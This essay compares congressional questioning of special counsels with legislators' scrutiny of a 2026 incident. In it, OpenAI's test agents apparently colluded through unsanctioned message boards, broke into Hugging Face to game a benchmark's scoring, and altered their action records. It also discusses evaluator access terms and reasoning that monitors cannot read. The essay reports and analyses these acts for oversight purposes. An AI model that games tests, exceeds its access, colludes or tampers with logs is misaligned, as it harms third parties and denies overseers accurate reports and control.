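Mueller declined well over a hundred times to answer a question or go beyond his report. He would not discuss how the FBI's inquiry began or a dossier on Trump by former British intelligence officer Christopher Steele, because the Justice Department was reviewing both. He also would not explain why he had not charged particular people, describe debates within his team, or comment on impeachment. Republicans who suspected bias in the investigation and Democrats who wanted a verdict on Trump were about equally frustrated.

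His most important mistake came when Representative Ted Lieu asked him to confirm that he hadn't charged Trump because of the department's opinion that a sitting president can't be indicted. Mueller said, "That is correct," which sounded as if he had found Trump guilty and only the policy had prevented charges. Because of the policy, Mueller had never decided whether Trump committed a crime. He corrected himself at the start of the afternoon hearing, telling members that his earlier answer was "not the correct way to say it" and that his office had reached no determination.

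The report was more reliable than Mueller himself on this point. But his written position was also hard to understand, and members reasonably wanted him to explain it. He could not help them much if he would only repeat the text. Questioning also could not produce the verdict many members wanted, because he had deliberately not reached one. If a report lacks a conclusion, a committee should first ask the authors, by letter if necessary, whether they have one.

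The hearings did reach people who would never read the 448-page report. About 13 million Americans watched on television, according to the ratings company Nielsen, and they mostly saw members reading from the report to its author.

Barr had redacted grand jury evidence, intelligence sources and methods, material that could harm continuing cases, and passages about people peripheral to the investigation from Mueller's report. Questioning Mueller could not reveal this material because the secrecy rules applied to him too. The House went to court for the grand jury material and won in two courts. The Supreme Court agreed in 2020 to hear the Justice Department's appeal, then set aside the lower ruling in 2021, after the dispute had become moot.

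### Robert Hur and the recording of President Biden

Robert Hur investigated classified documents found at President Joe Biden's home and former office. In February 2024, he reported that Biden had wilfully kept classified material as a private citizen, but that the evidence did not prove his guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Hur thought a jury would probably see Biden as a "sympathetic, well-meaning, elderly man with a poor memory". He relied partly on about five hours of interviews with the president in October 2023.

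Unlike Mueller, Hur explained his reasoning when he appeared before the House Judiciary Committee on 12 March. He argued that the report had to discuss Biden's memory because whether Biden had kept the documents on purpose depended on what he remembered. When a Democrat told Hur that he had exonerated Biden, Hur denied it and pointed out that the word did not appear in the report.

The Justice Department gave Congress a transcript of the interviews just before the hearing. The transcript supported some of Hur's account but added context. Hur had reported that Biden couldn't remember, even within several years, when his son Beau had died. In the transcript, Biden immediately gives the day and month but is unsure of the year. Hur had also told Biden that he seemed to have "photographic" recall of his house, but left this out of the report. Without the transcript, members might not have learned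 this from questioning Hur unless they already knew to ask about it.

House Republicans wanted the audio recording too. They argued that a transcript leaves out pauses and tone, which mattered because Hur's judgement concerned how Biden would come across to a jury. The Justice Department replied that Congress had every word it needed, and that releasing the recording would discourage future witnesses from agreeing to interviews. The White House accused Republicans of wanting clips to distort. On 16 May, Biden claimed executive privilege, a president's power to withhold some information from Congress and the courts. The House voted 216 to 207 on 12 June to hold Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt, but Garland's department declined to prosecute him. A month later, the House rejected a proposal to fine him $10,000 a day under its own authority.

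The news site Axios published the audio in May 2025, four months after Biden left office. The words largely matched the transcript, apart from fillers and repetitions the transcribers had left out. But listeners could hear a faint voice and long silences.

Bond and DePaulo's findings on transcripts suggest that Congress would have learned little more from a recording about whether Biden was lying. But Hur had also assessed Biden's memory and the impression he made, and a ten-second pause before a date is evidence of both. A transcript is a good substitute for a recording when the reader needs only the words, but a reader who wants to check a conclusion the author drew from the way someone spoke needs the recording.

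### Jack Smith's deposition and public hearings

Jack Smith brought two prosecutions against Trump, one over the classified documents at his Mar-a-Lago club in Florida and one over his attempts to overturn the 2020 election. Neither came to trial. Smith wrote a two-volume report, and the volume on the election became public in January 2025.

Jack Smith had offered to testify in public, but the House Judiciary Committee chose a closed deposition, held on 17 December 2025. The committee's *Deposition of Jack Smith* (2025) lists 25 members as present, a good turnout for a deposition. The questioning lasted more than eight hours, and the committee published a video and a 255-page transcript on 31 December.

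The deposition produced more detail than Mueller's hearings had. Smith told members that Republican allies of Trump had been willing to testify against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Jack Smith Says Trump Allies Were Willing to Testify Against Him* (2025). He also answered questions about subpoenas for Republican lawmakers' phone records. The Washington Examiner's *Jack Smith withheld names from judges who greenlit GOP lawmakers' phone records* highlighted his account that judges had approved secrecy for the subpoenas without knowing whose records they covered. The committee's majority was investigating Smith's methods at least as much as his findings. Eight hours of questioning with few interruptions was a good way to ask about those methods, because a prosecutor's report is unlikely to include much about methods that others might criticise.

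Smith then testified in public to the same House committee on 22 January 2026 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September. In his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jack Smith* (2026), he stood by his decisions and by what he had told the House. By then he had a strong reason to be careful, because in July the House committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, had asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting Smith for lying about the phone records at an earlier hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-special counsel Smith tells senators he won't 'be silenced' by Trump's threats* (2026). His lawyers said that his answers were truthful. In CBS News' *Ex-prosecutors say House GOP's Jack Smith criminal referral fails*, several former prosecutors said that the referral did not show a crime. Even a weak referral may persuade future investigators to say as little as possible.

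### The volume that nobody outside the department may read

Smith could not discuss the second volume, on the classified documents. Judge Aileen Cannon had dismissed the documents case in July 2024, ruling that the Justice Department had appointed him unlawfully, and in January 2025 she temporarily blocked the volume's release. To make sure he complied with her order, Smith did not reread the volume before he testified, according to Law & Crime's *Judge Cannon permanently buries Mar-a-Lago report on Trump*. In his Senate statement, he described the storage of documents in a bathroom and a ballroom, but attributed the account to the published indictments.

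Cannon made the ban permanent on 23 February 2026. According to CBS News' *Judge permanently blocks release of Jack Smith's report on Trump classified documents*, her main reasons were that Trump and his two former co-defendants were still entitled to the presumption of innocence and that the volume contained evidence protected by a court order. She also could not find an earlier special counsel who had published a report after bringing contested charges that ended without a finding of guilt.

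Smith's first volume is close to being such a case, since Trump had contested the election charges and they also ended without a verdict. Harry Litman, a former federal prosecutor who wants the second volume released, raises another objection in *Putting Jack Smith's Report Back Under Wraps*, arguing that concerns about grand jury evidence and privilege justify redactions but not the suppression of the whole volume. That seems right for those two concerns, but redactions would protect the co-defendants less, because the public already knows who they are and the dismissal leaves them no trial in which to answer the allegations.

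The ban also covers the volume's information and conclusions, so its limits are hard to determine. American Oversight, one of two groups suing for the volume, pointed out that the Justice Department gave Congress a memo in March 2026 with undisclosed details of the same investigation. In October, FBI agents asked for a second time what the order prevented them from disclosing, and the department opposed the request, according to Minsky's *Feds Say FBI Agents Can't Block Probe Of Mar-A-Lago Case* (2026). Congress has received parts of the evidence from a department that opposes publication, and it can't ask the author whether those parts are representative.

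The other group is the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech and open government. An appeals court refused the groups emergency help in March, but one of its judges said he expected Cannon not to let anyone destroy the volume during their appeal, according to Law & Crime's *Trump defeats 'drastic' attempt to stop Mar-a-Lago judge*. The court later set a hearing for 2 November 2026. Trump and his former co-defendants asked to delay it until January 2027 or later, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Opposes Further Delay in Court Hearing*. The court took the case off its calendar without setting a new date. The volume was still secret in early December, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Prosecutor Jack Smith Unveils 'Without Fear or Favor' Trump Tell-All*. Smith's book, due in February 2027, will reportedly leave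 out the volume's details.

### Why investigators keep to the text, and how committees reply

Mueller's concern about fairness is the most persuasive reason for an investigator to say little. Someone whom prosecutors decide not to charge has no trial and so no chance of an acquittal, and a damaging remark at a hearing may follow that person for life. Such a remark is also likely to be less careful than a written finding. Committees have a reply that is stronger for a president than for a junior aide. They say that they are judging how officials used public power, which doesn't require a criminal charge, and that they can hear testimony about private individuals in closed session.

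Secrecy rules leave an investigator less choice. Federal prosecutors may not reveal what happened before a grand jury unless an exception applies or a court permits it, even if Congress subpoenas them. Nadler's point that Mueller no longer worked for the department was a fair reply to the department's instructions, but it would not have freed Mueller from grand jury secrecy. Still, because these rules protect only particular information, they don't stop an author from explaining what a published sentence means, and committees are right to object when a witness uses them to avoid doing so.

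The third reason is consistency. Mueller's team had agreed on every word of its report, and his answer to Lieu shows how quickly one spoken reply can undo that. Smith's experience shows that testifying also carries a personal risk, because an opponent can compare hours of testimony with the documents and call any discrepancy a lie. Committees can reply that the people who wrote a report are the best people to correct a misreading, and that Barr's letter gave the public a misleading impression while Mueller kept quiet. They can also reduce the risk by sending difficult questions in advance and accepting written corrections. Mueller would probably have answered Lieu correctly the first time if Lieu had sent his question in a letter.

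## Two AI incidents in 2026: what the reports said and what questioning added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. On 26 August, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a report on the breach. Members of Congress disputed by letter how much OpenAI had disclosed. A Senate subcommittee then questioned the president of METR, which had led the outside investigation. The case makes it possible to compare what legislators had in writing with what they learned by asking.

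### The breach

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the breach partly to the test itself. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks could not be completed in the intended way, and agents given one of these tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

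OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds then worked together to trick the software that scored the test. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, because they expected the scoring software to check those records. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

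Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible, according to a letter from 29 US House members (Representative Casar's office, 2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another non-profit, and joined them under a contract with METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used its models for free to analyse the evidence, and they estimate that this use was worth about $400,000.

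The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later.

The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back for two more days after the team raised questions in its first draft about how OpenAI had selected the evidence, and for another two after the team noted gaps in its second draft. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way will probably make attacks look more common than they were. On the third visit,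 OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team ended up with about 1,300.

The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they didn't discover until their third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. They had completed three rounds of questions and answers with the company before any legislator opened the report. Andrew Green similarly advised British inquiries to put criticisms to people while still gathering evidence.

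### The main findings

| Finding | Figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 | The agents in the team's transcripts account for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity |
| Messages and files they exchanged | More than 70,000 | Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less |
| Agents that took part in the attack | About 700 | Some may have joined only briefly |
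| Transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record | At least 96, or about 7 per cent | AI software found these and missed others; all the known cases were small tests |
| Models involved | About 95 per cent an unreleased research model, 5 per cent GPT-5.6 Sol | A few agents may have run on other models |

Some of the figures depend heavily on definitions. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scoring, and came to around 50 per cent. Wijk and colleagues give both figures, so a careful reader does not need to ask about them, but a legislator who hears only one might need to.

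The investigators judged that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand the scoring, and less to steal answers. They relied on the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They couldn't always follow this text, and they marked the parts of their paraphrases where they were unsure what an agent had meant. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts in the published report, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

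Thirty extracts are too few for a member of Congress to check that judgement, so a committee could usefully have questioned the authors about it.

### What the investigators could not establish

The biggest gaps come from the scope. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans for preventing another breach. It did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had said at a conference that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope.

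The team also depended on OpenAI for its evidence. It could request data but could not search the company's systems, and it could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. An audit that relies this much on the company's word would rank near the bottom of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

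Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly deceptive act by one of the attackers without making the deception clear.

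Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them, and they expected their report to contain errors they had missed. Without AI, they could not have analysed so much material in the time they had.

Questioning the authors would not have solved this problem, because they don't know which errors they missed. A second team could look for errors by analysing the same transcripts with a different model. Justice Ginsburg suggested a similar retest for blood samples, but here OpenAI would have to agree to hand over the transcripts.

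OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state on the cover that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Without that assurance, readers could not tell how much was missing. But it applies only to the team's conclusions on the seven questions, and readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important. One of the redactions they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model.

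The authors also disclose that they were under pressure. METR depends on companies for access, and the authors knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an incident. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. A committee member could fairly have asked which judgement calls they meant, because the report does not explain and only the authors can.

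### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI released its technical report at the same time, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, so the two reports are not fully independent confirmation of the same facts. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. METR had not verified anything in it that the seven questions did not cover.

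OpenAI disclosed in its 26 August account that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board before the attack, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. This became the basis for the most serious accusation against the company.

### Casar's 23 questions and OpenAI's reply

Some members of Congress began asking questions before either report came out. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), wrote to OpenAI that they wanted to understand the limitations of security guardrails. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 23 numbered questions. They asked him to answer by 24 August and to publish the logs of the incident. The METR report, published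 two days after that deadline, answers some of their questions in detail but does not address others.

| What the members asked | What the METR report provides |
|---|---|
| When did the agents get into Hugging Face's systems? | 11 July, with a sequence of events |
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What was the aim, and how did the agents reason? | A long account with extracts from their reasoning |
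| Did they try to conceal what they were doing? | Yes, with examples and an estimate of how often they succeeded |
| When did OpenAI find out? | Out of scope |
| Had anyone warned OpenAI of the risk? | Out of scope |
| When could OpenAI have stopped it? | Out of scope |
| Did OpenAI follow its own rules for escalating an incident? | Out of scope |

The first four questions are about the agents, and the last four are about the company. METR might have investigated the last four under a broader agreement, but it would still have had to get much of the evidence from OpenAI's managers.

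The METR report also corrected some assumptions in the letter. The members had written about a single AI agent looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators described about 700 agents that were mainly looking for a way to trick the scoring. A hearing in early August might not have brought this out, because OpenAI was still working out what had happened. At that stage, three people with the transcripts were probably more useful to Congress than a witness would have been.

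According to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office, OpenAI replied by referring the members to its conference presentation, a blog post, the METR report and technical reports. OpenAI was therefore using the METR report as part of its answer, although the evaluators had not looked at half of what the members wanted to know.

On 2 September, Casar called the response insufficient. In a press release (Representative Casar's office, 2026), he said he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and complained that OpenAI had failed to release the logs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had provided some of the logs on 31 August. Both could be true if OpenAI gave some of them to members without publishing them.

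Casar also wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", and noted that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis. Private access is indeed different from publication, but few members of the public could make sense of a thousand transcripts of that length, and the logs might help someone repeat the attack. His complaint that the investigators were hand-picked is stronger. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams also objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in evaluators such as METR.

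Casar took his point about errors from the evaluators' own list of limitations, which puts evaluators in a difficult position. An evaluator who leaves out the weaknesses will look more convincing to a legislator who does not know what to ask. If legislators use such admissions mainly to dismiss a report, evaluators may include fewer of them in the next one. Legislators would do better to use the admissions as a list of questions for the evaluators.

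### Did OpenAI know and continue?

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour and said it had "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). He wanted documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. These included questions about why OpenAI had continued testing and about every earlier case in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

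Mother Jones reported that Hawley cited the METR investigation when he wrote that OpenAI knew about the behaviour and carried on. The METR report only weakly supports that claim. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but a researcher who said this in August may have learned of it in July. The team had also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and MeriTalk noted that METR had not determined when the company found out.

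OpenAI's own report is much better evidence. The Next Web argues that Hawley's charge is not speculative, because OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen an agent using the message board. A company has little reason to invent a fact that makes it look careless, so Hawley can rely on the admission without asking METR to confirm it. If he attributes the claim to METR, OpenAI can reply that METR never investigated it.

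Whether OpenAI was reckless is harder to settle. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Hawley's letter accuses the company of letting the agents work for weeks before the attack. But a team that notices one agent misusing a message board has not necessarily foreseen an attack on another company. The team and its managers should be asked what the team understood, whom it told, and whether anyone considered stopping the tests. Hawley was right to ask OpenAI for its reasons, though he judged the company before it had answered.

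According to CyberScoop, Hawley's redaction complaint was that OpenAI had left details out of its own technical report. If so, METR's assurance about redactions does not contradict him, because it does not cover that report. Hawley also told Altman that Congress had only the "limited information you disclosed to and allowed your partner auditors to investigate", so he relied on outside investigators while questioning how much they had been able to see. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of his inquiry, likewise called their investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

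On the same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He set a deadline of 24 September, and his questions covered the restrictions on the investigators, according to TechSpot. The METR team viewed its access more favorably. It called OpenAI very forthcoming and praised it for supplying more data each time the team returned. OpenAI seems to have supplied plenty of evidence about the seven questions while keeping the list of questions short.

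### The hearing of 30 September

Five witnesses testified under oath, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Besides METR's president, Chris Painter, they were:

- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another evaluator
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project

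The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists none of the three investigators as a witness, so Painter may have been only a stand-in for them on the details of the transcripts.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation Altman declined had arrived five days before the hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for the head of a large company, but OpenAI had known for three weeks what Hawley wanted to ask and could have offered someone else or another date.

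The senators held the hearing without OpenAI's chief executive. Unless OpenAI replied early, they also lacked its written answers to Hawley, which were due the next day.

The table compares the August report with what Painter told the subcommittee. The oral remarks come from Liu and from Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

| Subject | METR's report, 26 August | Painter's evidence, 30 September |
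|---|---|---|
| Agents OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | About 10,000 |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 | The same |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 | The same |
| Why they attacked Hugging Face | It grew out of a joint effort to trick the scoring | It was "just an offshoot" of a "much more ambitious goal" |
| Concealment | Agents tried to alter their records; where they gave a reason, it was to fool the scoring software, not people | Agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs |
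| Similar incidents elsewhere | Out of scope | His written testimony deals with patterns across the industry |
| What should change | Mostly out of scope | Companies and the government should publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents |

Nearly everything Liu reports Painter saying about the breach was already in the August report. Painter put some of it more plainly, and his remark that the attack was an offshoot probably helped senators understand what had happened better than several pages about scoring software would have. Liu does not separate Painter's opening statement from his answers, so it's hard to credit even these clearer explanations to the senators' questions.

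The one new figure conflicts with the written one. About 12 per cent of OpenAI's agents joined the message board if it launched 10,000, but only 4 per cent did if it launched 30,000. A senator needs to know which figure is closer to judge how common this behaviour is. Painter may have been counting only some of the agents or misspoken, or Liu may have misheard him. A question for the record would settle the matter. Until then, the written figure is safer to use because the investigators had time to check it.

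The investigators found no agent that gave hiding from OpenAI's staff as its reason for altering records, and the alterations they found were small tests. Accounts of the evidence at the hearing or in the press left out these qualifications, so a listener might well think that the agents were hiding from staff. The difference matters to anyone writing a law about AI systems that deceive people. A senator who had read the report could have asked Painter whom the agents were trying to deceive.

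METR's most substantial addition may have been the written testimony Painter submitted for the hearing, which covered the breach, industry-wide patterns and how to anticipate future incidents. In August, METR's investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to consider whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. METR could have published the testimony without an invitation from the Senate, but the invitation gave it a reason to write for legislators about matters that agreement had left out.

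### What came out in answer to questions

The most clearly useful exchange involved Hobbhahn, who had not worked on the August report. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model a year earlier had already seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand.

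Gallego and Hobbhahn then discussed how anyone could monitor or regulate such a system. Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical solution. Someone could train another model to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

Specialists already knew about the unreadable reasoning, so Gallego did not uncover a new fact. But in under a minute he got a date and an admission of ignorance from an expert, and the second answer made sense only because of the first. Unreadable reasoning also affected the August report, whose authors had to mark passages of the agents' reasoning that they could not understand. If such passages become more common, reports that depend on reading a model's reasoning will be harder to write and check. Liu does not mention any senator making that connection.

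Most of the questioning reported in the press was about what Congress should do next. Hawley kept returning to making companies pay for damage their agents cause. Ohm told the subcommittee that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they often require proof of intent, and he recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for serious harm even if it was not at fault. Republican senators worried about falling behind China, and Gallego doubted that China would let such agents operate unchecked. Gaudette described a failed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system had guided the attacker.

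This was a reasonable use of a hearing, because legislators have to decide about liability and an incident report cannot do that for them. But the hearing did very little to check the August report. No press account mentions a question about the investigators' use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in, or about which editorial judgements METR had made with its relationship with OpenAI in mind. Both points are in the report, and a staff interview would have been a good place to raise them.

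Painter could not have answered most of the questions Hawley had sent to Altman. METR did not know why OpenAI had continued testing, had no complete list of earlier incidents, and had not assessed whether OpenAI's new precautions would work.

### The Medicare disclosure in Australia

The second incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly gave notice of it late and by email, and its executives did not attend an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, answered questions from a joint committee.

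Only someone from the company could explain why nobody gave notice sooner or say who decided that an email was enough. Kwon's appearance gave Australian legislators the chance to put a follow-up question to an executive, which Hawley's subcommittee did not get on 30 September.

### Questions still open after the hearings

Krishnan reported that the Senate hearing ended without agreement on next steps. A lawsuit may eventually produce some of the evidence that Hawley wanted. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach, according to Liu. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI says the case is without merit. If the case goes ahead, the group's lawyers may be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath, though a settlement or early dismissal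 would prevent this.

The Democrats won control of the Senate in the November elections, so in January Hawley will lose the subcommittee chairmanship and the power to set its agenda. His successor could pursue the 16 questions, start again or drop the subject.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, want the new majority to question AI companies in public. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, held nine private forums on AI in 2023, and they argue that these left no comprehensive public record and contributed to the failure of several bills. Many bills fail after public hearings too, so the forums may have had little effect on these ones. But the complaint about the missing record also applies to the dozens of meetings that OpenAI cited when Altman declined to testify. OpenAI may have answered all of Hawley's questions in those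 meetings, but without a record, nobody who wasn't there can compare its answers with the August reports.

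## How findings are withheld, and what AI evaluators may publish or say

A legislator who reads an AI evaluator's report usually cannot tell whether the evaluator had to leave out an important finding. What an evaluator must leave out depends on the agreement it signed with the developer before starting work. Evaluators disclosed many of these terms during 2026, so a committee can often work out what kind of finding might be missing and whether to ask the evaluator or the company about it.

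### Five ways a finding can go missing

Suppose the software an AI company uses to monitor its agents fails for a weekend in March. That summer, an evaluator comes to work in the company's offices.

An evaluator's agreement may cover only April to June. If a failure happened in March, the evaluator won't have looked at that month, so a committee can't learn about the failure by questioning the evaluator. The committee can learn who chose the dates, and then ask the company about the earlier months.

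If the scope does include March, the evaluator may find the failure in the logs and write a paragraph about it, which the company redacts as confidential. A committee that notices the redaction can ask what the paragraph contained, but the agreement might not allow the evaluator to answer.

Or the company may receive a long report with a page about the failure, while the public gets a short summary that mentions "occasional gaps in monitoring". The summary has no redactions, so readers have less reason to be suspicious. The evaluator could supply the missing details, but they are also in the long report.

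Some agreements also forbid the evaluator to reveal that the company removed something, so the published text looks complete. A committee member can ask whether anything is missing, but if evaluators always decline to answer, the member can't learn from a refusal whether anything was removed.

Finally, the evaluator may know about the failure only because an engineer mentioned it over lunch. An agreement may bar the evaluator from publishing what staff say unless the company confirms it. Even if the evaluator could repeat the remark to a committee, it would be second-hand, and the committee would do better to get the engineer's name and question them directly.

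A narrow scope is the hardest of these to overcome by questioning, because the evaluator never learns the fact. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, even though many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise when the company uses a model internally, long before the public gets it.

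METR asked for a much wider scope in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to establish which safeguards had been active, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. They would need to run the models, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

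### What METR could publish between May and October

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies which publication terms they gave outside evaluators. Under the most open option listed, evaluators could publish without the company's approval once the model was released. Under other options, evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, the company promised to reprint their report unredacted in its own document about the model, or the company could publish the report itself after a review.

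METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary for one evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR prepared private reports as well as the public one, which documents 44 incidents, according to The Decoder.

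The public report includes a statement about redactions by all four companies. Like the statement in the August report, it covers only information "important to our conclusions", so a committee should ask METR whether anything a company removed is relevant to the committee's own questions. The committee could also ask the company for any private report the company received.

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note at the top, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required "review and approval of this post" because METR had received sensitive information. A right of approval can be stronger than a right to redact, since a company may be able to stop the whole publication by withholding approval. METR at least told readers about the condition, and a committee could ask what changed during the review.

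METR accepted tighter publication terms in a pilot with Redwood Research at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. They did disclose this restriction, so readers know that a passage could be missing without any sign of it. Both organisations expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

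In a case like the pilot, a committee should want the full report before it questions anyone, because two researchers' memories would be a poor substitute for 61 pages. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", so their notes may have stayed there too, and a subpoena to METR for its working papers might produce very little. The committee could instead subpoena OpenAI for the 61-page report and the notes.

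A committee can also draw questions from the summary without seeing the rest. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, and the evaluators said they had not verified this. The committee could write to OpenAI and ask who had verified the fixes.

### The four agreements of 16 November

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have access similar to an OpenAI employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company. It said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on AI safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

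The table compares the agreements. It draws on Transluce's own statement and on passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements that the newsletter thezvi quotes.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction and limits on using staff conversations |
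| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Its findings, under OpenAI's general promise to the assessors |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

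METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents. The two have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well, but they have not settled the scope of that second assessment. A legislator who reads METR's eventual report should therefore not take it as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

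Goodfire has a different role, which is to help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. thezvi compares this to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a committee that wants OpenAI's claims checked should probably start with the other three.

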